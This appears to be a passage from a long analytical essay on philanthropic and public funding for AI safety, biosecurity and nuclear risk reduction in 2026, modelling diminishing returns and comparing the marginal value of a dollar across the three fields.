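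The OpenAI Foundation is the other large newcomer. Taylor describes its biosecurity work as detecting, preventing and limiting both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. The equal split used earlier for model safety would also give biosecurity $83 million. Counting half of that, because some of the work targets natural outbreaks, leaves about $40 million. That brings total biosecurity philanthropy to roughly $180 million in 2026. It could be as low as $60 million if grants are spread over three years and the OpenAI Foundation spends nothing, or as high as $380 million if all the money goes out within the year.

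Public funding is larger, but the figures for it are older and rougher. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, planned to spend $3.5 billion from 2022 to 2026, an average of $700 million a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded roughly $900 million over 2023 and 2024, mainly to help poorer countries with surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The US Congress was giving about $3 billion a year to programmes that develop and stockpile vaccines and drugs for emergencies.

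CEPI deserves a fairly high weight, perhaps 0.5, because it works on making vaccines quickly against new pathogens. The Pandemic Fund might get 0.2. The American programmes might get 0.25, since a lot of their money goes on known threats such as anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Adding philanthropy to these weighted sums gives a total of about $1.4 billion. The total falls to $0.5 billion if every weight is 0.1 and the low figure for philanthropy is used, and rises to $2.8 billion if the weights are doubled and the high figure is used.

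The $3 billion figure for the US predates the 2025 cuts. In August of that year, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. At a weight of 0.25, every $400 million of annual cuts takes $100 million off the field's total. But mRNA work deserves a higher weight than a stockpile of anthrax drugs, because manufacturers can quickly redesign mRNA vaccines for a new pathogen. The closure of the US Agency for International Development in the same year also ended much American support for outbreak surveillance abroad. New private money for biosecurity may therefore be partly replacing lost public money.

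### Whether AI has drained the other fields

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has grown about as fast as its AI safety funding. For each dollar it committed to biosecurity, it committed $5.60 to AI safety in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025. If the 2026 totals come out at $1 billion for AI safety and $200 million for biosecurity, the figure will be $5.00, and both budgets will have grown five- or sixfold since 2024. Many people who worry about nuclear war or pandemics suspect that AI has taken their funding, but this record doesn't support that for biosecurity.

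Concern about AI may have brought in some of this money. The OpenAI Foundation runs its biosecurity work inside a programme on the dangers of AI, so that money would probably not exist without that concern. The link is less direct at Coefficient Giving, where one team leads both AI and biosecurity. The funder expects new philanthropic money to reach both areas, but its leaders explain the urgency mainly in terms of AI. Todd observed in 2024 that even people working on biological risk were "pretty focused" on its overlap with AI. The growth in biosecurity funding may therefore favour work on AI-enabled attacks, and work on other routes to an engineered pandemic could be less well funded than the total suggests.

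Biosecurity's growth weakens the counterweight argument, which depends on marginal value outside AI safety having held steady or risen. If returns diminish in AI safety, they diminish in biosecurity too, and the same funder has expanded both at about the same rate. The cuts in public money have the opposite effect, raising the marginal value of donations to biosecurity. A donor who applies the argument to biosecurity has to rely on those cuts or on the possibility that AI has raised the stakes.

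Nuclear philanthropy began to shrink for reasons other than AI. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a former MacArthur vice president's count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in the 2000s. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted their grants had helped end the Cold War.

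MacArthur also had its own reasons for leaving the nuclear field. It had always meant its nuclear programme to be temporary, and it paid for an outside evaluation in 2020. The evaluators found that its grantees had reduced nuclear risk but saw no clear path to the programme's main goals, which were a stronger nuclear regime by 2025 and an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur doesn't mention AI among its reasons, and it announced its exit more than a year before ChatGPT came out. According to *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, a 2022 op-ed in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, nuclear work received less than 1% of the previous year's peace and security funding.

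AI safety could still have kept other funders from replacing the lost money. Todd estimated that AI safety and related issues took at least 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risk, and that nuclear security got almost nothing from the movement. A commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply double nuclear philanthropy, since this would take only a tiny share of its budget. Todd replied that AI safety and the worst biological risks were probably more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar field use up staff time that could go to larger ones. If he is right, growth in AI safety hurts nuclear work by giving grant-makers better uses for their time, but the evidence for this is one informed person's opinion. Todd also said that some effort had moved into AI safety, but his example was Rethink Priorities setting up an AI policy think tank, and he didn't suggest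 that its staff came from nuclear work.

Small amounts of money flow in the other direction. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of how AI affects nuclear, biological and other global risks. The study came from the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945. The US Department of Energy wants its nuclear experts to assess what advanced AI models can reveal about nuclear weapons, and it wants its laboratories to help enforce export controls on semiconductors. The non-proliferation budget pays for both tasks, so a little of the money in the nuclear total already goes to AI policy.

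### Four ways to rank the fields

The table compares the middle estimates for 2026. The risk figures in the last row come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war.

| Measure | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear risk reduction | Most to least neglected |
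|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $790 million | $180 million | $35 million | Nuclear, biosecurity, AI |
| All relevant spending | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | No clear order |
| People (FTEs) | 1,500 | 2,200 | 3,300 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear |
| All relevant spending per percentage point of existential risk | $120 million | $420 million | $12 billion | AI, biosecurity, nuclear |

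Nuclear risk reduction goes from the most neglected field to the least when public budgets are counted, because governments and the IAEA supply about 97% of its money. They also supply a large share of biosecurity's money, while AI safety gets about two thirds of its total from philanthropy. AI safety receives the most in foundation grants, but the three fields are similar in size once public budgets are included. The ranges for total spending overlap almost completely, and different weights for American vaccine stockpiles or detection research could put any of the three first.

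The ranking by number of people is the weakest. The AI safety figure comes mostly from a list of organisations, while the nuclear and biosecurity figures come from dividing funding by an assumed cost per person. That cost is $300,000 in philanthropy, $400,000 in the American nuclear programme and $750,000 in public biosecurity, where much of the money buys trials and doses. The nuclear total also includes about 800 inspectors. The Korea Times reports that they make almost 3,000 inspection visits and similar checks a year, fewer than four each, so the 800 may include analysts and support staff. NNSA publishes a total of 1,992 federal staff, but they also oversee warhead production, and the national laboratories do much of the non-proliferation work. Dividing AI safety's $1.2 billion by $400,000 would give 3,000 people, close to the nuclear figure, so the order in the table depends heavily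 on the method.

Spending per unit of risk depends heavily on the risk estimate. Nuclear work would match AI safety's $120 million per point only if nuclear war carried a 10% existential risk, a hundred times Ord's figure. In the comments on Todd's post, Ord explained that he had assumed a collapse of civilisation was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery, so that collapse roughly doubled his estimate. He did not count the ways a nuclear crisis could worsen other existential risks, for example by pushing governments to deploy dangerous technology in a hurry, and including them would make nuclear work look more neglected. It would look less neglected under the estimate of another commenter, Vasco Grilo, who put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war more than 800,000 times lower than Ord's assumptions imply.

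Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might instead measure spending against the chance of a nuclear war. Ruhl averages several forecasts to get a chance of about 1% a year. He also cites an average of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which compounds to about 32% over a century. The world spends about $38 million on nuclear risk per percentage point of that 32%, less than a third of what it spends per point on AI. The comparison is loose, because such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more without ending humanity, but it can move nuclear risk from the least neglected field to the most neglected.

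Different rows of the table matter to donors and workers. Spending on IAEA inspectors still leaves donors the chance to fund unofficial talks between rival governments, and Toma argues that private money is needed as a check on governments, whose narrow view of national security can conflict with everyone else's interest in survival. The first row is therefore the most relevant for most donors, and by that measure AI safety is now the least neglected field, with over four times the private money of biosecurity and more than 20 times that of nuclear work. Total spending, where AI safety has no clear lead, matters more to a worker who would be happy in a government laboratory.

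A donor who looks only at private money still has to adjust for the size of the risk. AI safety and biosecurity receive the same philanthropy per unit of risk if AI is about 4.4 times as dangerous as biological threats. Ord's estimates make AI three times as dangerous, so biosecurity is slightly more neglected. Cotra's ranges make AI 7 to 30 times as dangerous, so AI safety is more neglected even though it receives more philanthropy.

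## How to choose a returns curve

If returns are logarithmic, a private dollar does equal good in AI safety and biosecurity at a risk ratio of about 4.4. If marginal value falls only with the square root of resources, this break-even ratio is about 2. If it falls more steeply than in the logarithmic case, the ratio could be 9. Ord's and Cotra's estimates of the risk ratio range from 3 to 30, so the choice of curve can decide which field a donor should support.

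### What the curvature means

With logarithmic returns (η = 1), the total good done in a field is S ln R, plus a constant that makes no difference to decisions, and each doubling of resources adds S × ln 2, or about 0.69 S. For any other η, where marginal value is S / R^η, the total is:

$$\text{total value}=\frac{S\,R^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}+\text{constant}\quad(\eta\neq 1)$$

The table gives the number of times by which marginal value shrinks as a field grows.

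| η | Field doubles | Field grows tenfold | Field grows a hundredfold | Good done by each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no fall) | 1 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.7 times as much |

When η is 1 or less, there is no limit to the good a field could do with more money, though large gains may take a great deal of it. When η is above 1, there is a limit. At η = 1.5, a tenfold increase in funding achieves 68% of the good that unlimited further funding could. If that share seems too high for a particular field, a lower η fits better.

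Changing η also changes what S means, because S is the marginal value at R = 1, and R = 1 could be one dollar or one billion dollars depending on the units. Starting from an estimate of marginal value at a known level of resources, R₀, and multiplying it by (R₀ / R)^η is safer. When η is 1 or more, the formula also gives the first dollar infinite value, so it can only describe a field that already exists.

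### The argument for logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, derived logarithmic returns from assumptions about the problems in a field:

- The field has many problems, each of which people need to solve only once, and they are not too similar.
- Their difficulties span several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each level.
- Harder problems are no more and no less valuable than easy ones.
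- No single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and every solution does one unit of good. If people solve the cheapest first, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Total spending of $10 million, $110 million and $1.11 billion therefore achieves 10, 20 and 30 units. Each increase of about tenfold in total spending adds 10 units, so the returns curve is roughly logarithmic.

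The logarithmic curve depends heavily on the third assumption. If solving each $100 million problem did ten times as much good as solving a $10 million one, returns between those levels would not diminish. If the easiest problems were also the most valuable, returns would diminish faster than a logarithmic curve implies.

People rarely know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt considered other ways to choose. Someone who knew every cost and benefit would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to cost, while someone who knew nothing might work on every problem in parallel. He argued that both approaches give roughly logarithmic returns through the middle of a field's life, and that real researchers fall between the two.

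He tested the parallel approach with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of resources and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. After 200 units, the field has solved 16 problems. Each of the remaining 84 needs about 0.1 more units before the next one is solved, so the next solution takes about 9 units in total. After 1,000 units, the field has solved 58. Each of the remaining 42 needs about 0.8 more units, so the next solution takes about 34. Between 200 and 1,000 units, marginal value falls by a factor of about 3.9. Under logarithmic returns, it would fall by a factor of 5.

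Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. The implied η is about 0.84 over the first interval and 0.5 over the second. The marginal return falls more slowly because each solved problem leaves more effort for the others, and no problems remain after about 2,600 units. With 200 problems, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.9 over the second interval, close to the logarithmic 2. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like this, since work on a subject usually raises new questions. If he is right, his example is a reason to expect η slightly below 1 only in a field with a fixed list of tasks.

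A grant-maker can approach the same question by looking at the available opportunities. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, proves that marginal value follows S / R^η exactly if funders take the best opportunities first and cost-effectiveness follows a power law, which means that weak opportunities outnumber strong ones by a regular proportion. Grant-makers can therefore estimate η by asking how much they could fund in total if they accepted projects half as good as their current minimum.

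- Twice as much implies η = 1.
- Four times as much implies η = 0.5.
- Only 1.6 times as much implies η = 1.5.

According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's work in 2021, which implies more than six times as much. Its staff have also described logarithmic returns as their default for grant-making. Cotton-Barratt commented on the post that a power law might suit research funding, because a funder who advertises can find plenty of mediocre research to fund. He still preferred his own model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. So a donor should expect a flatter curve for the number of acceptable grants than for the number of breakthroughs.

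### One problem of unknown difficulty

The fourth assumption excludes fields where one discovery, such as a reliable method for aligning very capable AI, matters most. Cotton-Barratt treated the difficulty of such a problem as a threshold, D, which nobody knows in advance. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem.

If people are unsure even of the order of magnitude, a simple approximation is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then:

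$$P(\text{solved by } z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

Suppose success requires total spending of between $100 million and $100 billion, and that within this range each tenfold increase in spending adds a one-third chance of success, or about 10 percentage points per doubling. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though success itself would come in a single jump.

If the field reaches $1 billion without a solution, D must be above $1 billion, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 10% to 15%. If it reaches $10 billion and still has no solution, the chance of success per extra dollar is a fifth of what it was at $1 billion, whereas the logarithmic curve predicts a tenth. This assumes that $100 billion would certainly be enough. Under a power law with no upper limit, the chance per extra dollar falls to a tenth.

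Years without success can also mean that people tried the wrong approaches. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu models someone who can't tell whether a failure came from a bad idea or a hard problem. The best strategy in the model alternates between new approaches and old ones, so lines of work that once looked exhausted can still offer good opportunities.

The wider the range of possible difficulties, the less any one donor can achieve. If the difficulty D could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, doubling the resources spent on a problem adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of solving it. A donor also can't infer from a 50% chance of solving AI alignment that extra work will make much difference. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* gives the example of a council vote that has even odds of passing. If the members are undecided, a campaign could change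 the result. If they will all follow a mayor whose view is already fixed but unknown, the odds are still even, but the campaign is nearly useless.

### Yearly spending and accumulated spending

In these models z is the total spent so far, while the usual estimates of neglectedness use yearly spending. Two fields with equal budgets today can have very different totals. If a field's spending doubles every year, its total is about two years' spending at the current rate. If spending grows at 3% a year, the total is about 34 years' worth.

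Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, showed when yearly spending is the right number. Suppose that somebody will eventually solve the problem, so that an extra dollar only brings the solution forward. A dollar is a larger share of a small yearly budget, and so it brings the solution forward by more. If funding grows steadily and other funders don't react, the value of the dollar is approximately:

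$$\frac{p\,B}{R\,\ln(y/z)}$$

B is the yearly benefit of having the solution, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. His example was nuclear fusion, with yearly spending of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. On these assumptions, each extra dollar would be worth about $22.

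This reasoning fails when there is a deadline, because a solution that arrives after the catastrophe is useless. The value of a donation then depends on the total spent by the deadline. If a field has spent $3 billion and will spend another $12 billion by then, the next dollar adds to a total of $15 billion. Under logarithmic returns, its value is a fifth of what you would calculate from the $3 billion already spent. This matters for anyone who expects both advanced AI and large new donations within a few years. The main exception is early work that makes later work more productive, such as training the people who will supervise it.

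### Evidence from other fields

If returns are logarithmic and resources grow by a constant percentage each year, a field should produce the same amount every year. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) looked for this pattern. American regulators had approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while research spending grew exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. This pattern helps to distinguish between the curves, because with exponentially growing resources, output would speed up if η were 0.5 and dwindle if η were 1.5.

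Computer chips have improved exponentially even though the returns to research on them appear to be diminishing. Cotton-Barratt suggested that each breakthrough multiplies performance, so a steady flow of breakthroughs gives exponential improvement. But Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that keeping up this regular improvement, known as Moore's law, is becoming more expensive, and that economically important ideas may be getting harder to find.

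These examples are weaker than they look, because the cost of a drug depends on more than how many easy discoveries remain. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that it was unclear whether the loss of easy discoveries explained the whole trend. Each example also has a countable output, but reductions in existential risk are much harder to measure.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root (η = 0.5) in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is an imperfect measure of progress, so the study is a reason to consider 0.5 for a new field, but it doesn't measure the field's returns.

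Others have proposed curves on which returns diminish faster or slower than logarithmically. The EA Forum's page *Diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens, who argues that existential-risk work shows no detectable diminishing returns. His claim is compatible with a moderate η. At η = 0.5, doubling resources lowers marginal value by only 29%, and estimates of a grant's effect on existential risk are far less precise than that.

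*Against much financial risk tolerance*, a post about how philanthropists should invest, includes a discussion of curves on which returns diminish faster than logarithmically. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, objected to these curves partly because a cause contains many sub-causes. When returns fall in one area, funders can move money to another. Returns should therefore diminish more slowly in a broadly defined field, so a donor shouldn't use the same η for AI safety as for a single method within it.

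### Where the law fails

Start-up costs are the most common reason for rising returns. A laboratory that needs $10 million before it can open achieves nothing with only $9 million. Political campaigns have thresholds too, because a treaty that falls one vote short has no legal force. Whole fields can also need a critical mass when researchers depend on colleagues to review their work and employers to hire their students. The 80,000 Hours figure of about 100 people is a rough guide to the size at which this effect ends.

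In these cases the value of the next dollar is a poor guide, and a donor should compare whole projects. Suppose a project costs $10 million, has a 30% chance of success and would do 100 units of good if it succeeds. Its expected value is 3 units per $1 million. A rival project does 2 units of good per $1 million from the first dollar. A donor with $10 million should choose the first project. A donor with $1 million should do so only if others will provide the remaining $9 million.

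A field can have diminishing returns even when a project within it has rising returns. Funders can pay for the best projects first, and uncertainty about how much money a project needs smooths the curve. If a campaign might need anything from $1 million to $100 million to succeed, each doubling of its budget within that range has some chance of reaching the amount it needs.

Returns can also depend on whether a charity expects the money. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Returns functions and funding gaps* pointed out that a charity can have increasing returns to money it expects, because it can plan around a larger budget, while unexpected money is more likely to have diminishing returns. The same sum may therefore have a higher η if it arrives this month than if the charity knows about it two years ahead. An estimate of η from a sudden inflow will be too pessimistic for a donor who makes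 long commitments.

Some tasks, such as buying protective masks for essential workers, have roughly constant returns until they are complete. The second million masks protect about as many people as the first million, but masks beyond what the workers need protect almost nobody. A curve with η near 0 fits until the stockpile is complete, but no smooth curve fits the sudden drop that follows.

### How much tractability can vary

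Tractability is the part of S that people find hardest to estimate. Cotton-Barratt's formula suggests that mistakes here usually have a limited effect, because the remaining difficulty enters through a logarithm. ln(y/z) is 2.3 if a problem might take up to 10 times the work done so far, and 13.8 if it might take up to a million times as much. A 100,000-fold difference in the upper limit therefore changes the value of an extra dollar only sixfold.

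In a 2022 post listed as further reading on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, Thomas Kwa estimated that most problems fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline is a problem where doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same chance, and most solvable problems aren't that hard. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier, and such opportunities rarely stay open for long.

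The argument assumes that returns are logarithmic and that there is some plausible way to make progress. Nobody could build a perpetual motion machine, whatever their budget, and Cotton-Barratt gave sending people to other stars as an example of a goal too distant for the model. A field can also be neglected because it is intractable, for example if the law stops foreign donors from funding the only people who could help. Even Kwa's limits allow a tenfold error in either direction, which could reverse a ranking based on Cotra's 7-to-30-fold difference in risk.

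### Matching the curve to the field

| Feature of the field | Curve to start with |
|---|---|
| Many unlike problems, with difficulties over several orders of magnitude | η = 1 |
| A young field where people can easily open new lines of work | η between 0.5 and 1 |
| One decisive problem of unknown difficulty | η = 1 for expected value, with a small effect per doubling if the range of difficulty is wide |
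| A known task that people repeat until it is done | η near 0, then a sudden drop |
| High start-up costs, a vote to win, or fewer than about 100 people | Rising returns: compare whole projects |
| Money that arrives faster than a field can hire | η above 1 for this year's money, lower for planned money |
| A deadline | R is the total expected by the deadline |
| A fixed list of problems, nearly finished | Zero marginal value once the list runs out |

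These values of η are judgments, and a donor should try at least two of them.

AI safety is a young field with many separate problems, from interpretability to regulation, and it already has well over 100 people. Someone choosing a career in it might reasonably use an η between 0.5 and 1, because new lines of work will have time to open. A donor deciding what to do with a windfall should use 1 or more, since recipients still have to hire people to spend it. Estimating how far returns have fallen requires evidence from the field's grants and hiring. If a single alignment problem dominates, η = 1 still describes the expected returns, but if the deadline is short, today's R should include the billions that Anthropic's staff may give over the next few years.

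In nuclear policy, the choice of R matters more than the choice of η. With logarithmic returns, a donation looks 34 times as valuable if R includes only the $35 million from private donors instead of all $1.2 billion of relevant spending. The smaller figure is right for work that governments can't do themselves, and the larger one for research on detection, which government laboratories already do.

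If private donations fall from $47 million to $35 million, the next dollar becomes 1.3 times as valuable on a logarithmic curve. But at $300,000 a person, $35 million pays for about 117 people, which is close to the size at which critical mass may matter. If the cuts broke up teams whose members depended on each other, the next dollar may do less than before, and only a grant large enough to rebuild a team would do much good. A donor can check this by asking whether the organisations that lost money have kept their specialists.

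Different kinds of biosecurity work need different curves. Research on detecting unknown pathogens fits the logarithmic curve because it contains many problems of uncertain difficulty. Stockpiles of protective equipment have nearly constant returns until they are large enough. Restrictions on the ingredients of biological weapons may have rising returns. An attacker can go to any supplier that doesn't take part, so persuading the last few suppliers could be worth more than persuading the first. A donor to an unfinished stockpile therefore has less reason to worry about the recent growth in biosecurity funding than a donor to research.

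## How to compare an extra dollar across AI, nuclear and biological risk

Once a donor has chosen a returns curve, comparing two fields takes a single division. If AI safety and some other field, X, have the same η, then:

$$\frac{\text{marginal value in AI safety}}{\text{marginal value in X}}=\frac{S_{AI}}{S_X}\times\left(\frac{R_X}{R_{AI}}\right)^{\eta}$$

The next dollar does more good in AI safety if the result is above 1, and in X if it is below 1. The stakes ratio, S_AI / S_X, is how many times as much good the next dollar would do in AI safety as in X if both fields had the same resources. The other factor lowers the result as AI safety becomes better funded than X.

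The two fields break even when the result is exactly 1. Rearranging gives the funding ratio at which this happens:

$$\frac{R_{AI}}{R_X}=\left(\frac{S_{AI}}{S_X}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

If the stakes ratio S_AI / S_X is 3, an extra dollar does equal good in both fields when AI safety has 3 times the money of X under logarithmic returns (η = 1), 9 times at η = 0.5 and about twice at η = 1.5. A donor who doesn't know η can calculate the value at which the fields tie, η = ln(S_AI / S_X) / ln(R_AI / R_X). If that value is far outside the plausible range, the choice of η doesn't affect the decision.

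### A worked example with Ord's estimates

Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If the fields are equally tractable, meaning that at equal funding the next dollar would remove the same share of each risk, these estimates give a stakes ratio of 3 for AI against biosecurity and 100 for AI against nuclear risk.

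In 2026, private funders are committing roughly $1 billion to AI safety, $150 million to biosecurity and $30 million to nuclear work. At these levels, and under logarithmic returns, a dollar for AI safety does 100 × 30/1,000 = 3 times as much good as one for nuclear work, and 3 × 150/1,000 = 0.45 times as much as one for biosecurity.

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η at which the fields tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
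| AI safety compared with biosecurity | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| AI safety compared with nuclear work | 17 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

For a career in AI safety, an η between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable, and across that range an extra dollar for AI safety goes from nearly as valuable as one for biosecurity to clearly less valuable. Nuclear work overtakes AI safety only if η is above 1.3, which might apply to a windfall that recipients can't spend well this year. The order stays the same with the middle estimates of actual 2026 spending, which are $790 million for AI safety, $180 million for biosecurity and $35 million for nuclear work. With those figures and logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for AI safety is 0.68 times as valuable as one for biosecurity and 4.4 times as valuable as one for nuclear work. 80,000 Hours would consider every result in the table close, since none reaches a thirtyfold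 difference.

### Other budgets and other risk estimates

Counting government and company money changes the answer. Total relevant spending becomes $1.2 billion for AI safety, $1.4 billion for biosecurity and $1.2 billion for nuclear work, and an extra dollar for AI safety does 3.5 times as much good as one for biosecurity and 100 times as much as one for nuclear work. The shape of the diminishing returns curve then hardly matters, because the formula raises the funding ratio to the power η and that ratio is close to 1.

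Most donors should assume that some, but not all, public and company money competes with private projects. If a tenth of it does, an extra dollar for AI safety does about as much good as one for biosecurity (a ratio of 1.1) and about 18 times as much as one for nuclear work.

Risk estimates differ more than budgets do. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, an EA Forum post, estimates expected deaths from disasters that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Over the longest of its three periods, it gives 39.3 million for AI, 7.7 million for nuclear war and 1.2 million for biological disasters. These figures put the stakes for AI at about 33 times those for biological risk and 5 times those for nuclear war, whereas Ord's ratios are about 3 and 100.

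| Source of the risk estimate | AI safety vs biosecurity, private money | AI safety vs biosecurity, all money | AI safety vs nuclear work, private money | AI safety vs nuclear work, all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.45 | 3.5 | 3 | 100 |
| Cotra | 1 to 4.5 | 8 to 35 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Expected extinction deaths | 4.9 | 38 | 0.15 | 5 |

All the results in the table assume logarithmic returns. If only private money is counted, Ord's figures rank biosecurity first and nuclear work last, and expected deaths give the reverse order. The expected deaths leave out catastrophes that ruin humanity's future without killing nearly everyone, so they fit the definition of existential risk less well than Ord's estimates do. They also depend heavily on the period covered. Over the shortest period, expected deaths from nuclear war are nine times those from AI.

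Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold error in the stakes ratio changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the funding ratio, so the stakes ratio matters more because it is less certain. For biosecurity, moving from Ord's figures to the expected deaths changes the answer 11-fold, compared with 8-fold for adding public money and 7-fold for moving η from 0.5 to 1.5. For nuclear war, the largest disagreement is over whether a war would end humanity's prospects or be a disaster from which people recover. Grilo's very low extinction estimate would rule out nuclear work for anyone who cares only about extinction.

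### Why a risk estimate is only part of the stakes

Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as precise, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude". If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true ratio of the stakes in AI to those in engineered pandemics could be between about 0.3 and 30, and an extra dollar for AI safety could do between 0.05 and 4.5 times as much good as one for biosecurity. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that exact probabilities matter even when a risk is clearly too high and too neglected. This is surely right for a donor choosing between two neglected risks, because the choice depends on the ratio between them.

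Ord's figures also cover a whole century, while most projects work for a shorter time. If an arms control agreement or a pandemic plan lasts 20 years and the yearly risk is constant, it can affect about a fifth of the century's risk. If nearly all the danger from AI falls within the next 20 years, AI safety work done now can affect nearly all of it. On these assumptions, AI safety's advantage over nuclear work grows from 3 to 15, and its ratio to biosecurity rises from 0.45 to about 2.3. A donor who expects advanced AI soon should therefore make this correction when using century-long risks.

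A forecast of risk usually accounts for the work people will do to prevent the catastrophe. A low forecast can therefore mean that the problem is small or that the forecaster expects others to deal with it. It is a reason to give less only if the problem is small.

The largest omission is tractability. Under logarithmic returns, S is the product of the value of the future, the probability of losing it, and the share of that probability removed by a given percentage increase in resources. Ord's estimates supply only the probability. To estimate the share removed, a modeller has to describe what the money would buy.

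### Resilient foods against AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for one response to nuclear war in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Smoke from cities burned in a war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for 5 to 10 years. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The proposal is to spend up to about $100 million on planning and research so that governments and companies could scale up production quickly after a disaster.

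The team built a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times and records the spread of results. They ran it with two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose one set, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose the other. The average values were:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
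| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

For AI safety, the model assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on the problem by the time dangerous systems arrive, at a career cost of $6 million each, or $3 billion in total. Doubling that work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes on average, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. Each new researcher also draws others in, so hiring one eventually adds 2.3 to the field.

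The model assumes logarithmic returns for both AI safety and resilient foods. The table shows how many times as cost-effective resilient foods are as AI safety, according to the model. The figures in brackets are the model's estimates of the probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
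| The average dollar of the programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

The fall from 400 to 6 reflects diminishing returns. Less than $1 million had been spent on resilient foods when the paper was written, so the first dollars looked extremely valuable. A donor who quotes the 400 is using a figure for a field about 3,000 times smaller than the one it competes with.

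The survey is weak evidence. Only 8 of 32 researchers replied, and four of those who did had ties to ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. The questions also assumed that preparation would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that uncertainty about the far future greatly reduces their overall confidence. Sandberg's more cautious inputs still favour resilient foods, and this result is better evidence than the survey's larger numbers.

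But the team's result depends as much on its estimates of the stakes as on neglectedness. If the yearly chance of war stays constant, Sandberg's inputs imply that nuclear war reduces humanity's expected potential by about 3% over a century, and the survey inputs imply 19%. The model's average for AI is about 5%. The ratio of AI's stakes to nuclear war's is therefore about 2 in Sandberg's version and 0.3 in the survey version, compared with Ord's 100.

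Using Ord's two estimates in Sandberg's version makes AI nearly twice as dangerous and nuclear war about 28 times less dangerous, which cuts the value of resilient foods relative to AI safety by a factor of about 50. The next dollar for resilient foods in 2022 would still have been twice as good as a dollar for AI safety, but the average dollar of the programme would have been only a fifth as good. The paper reports that its conclusion reverses only if three to five of the most important inputs take pessimistic values at once. Accepting Ord's estimates of both risks is enough to reverse it for the whole programme, though not for the first dollars.

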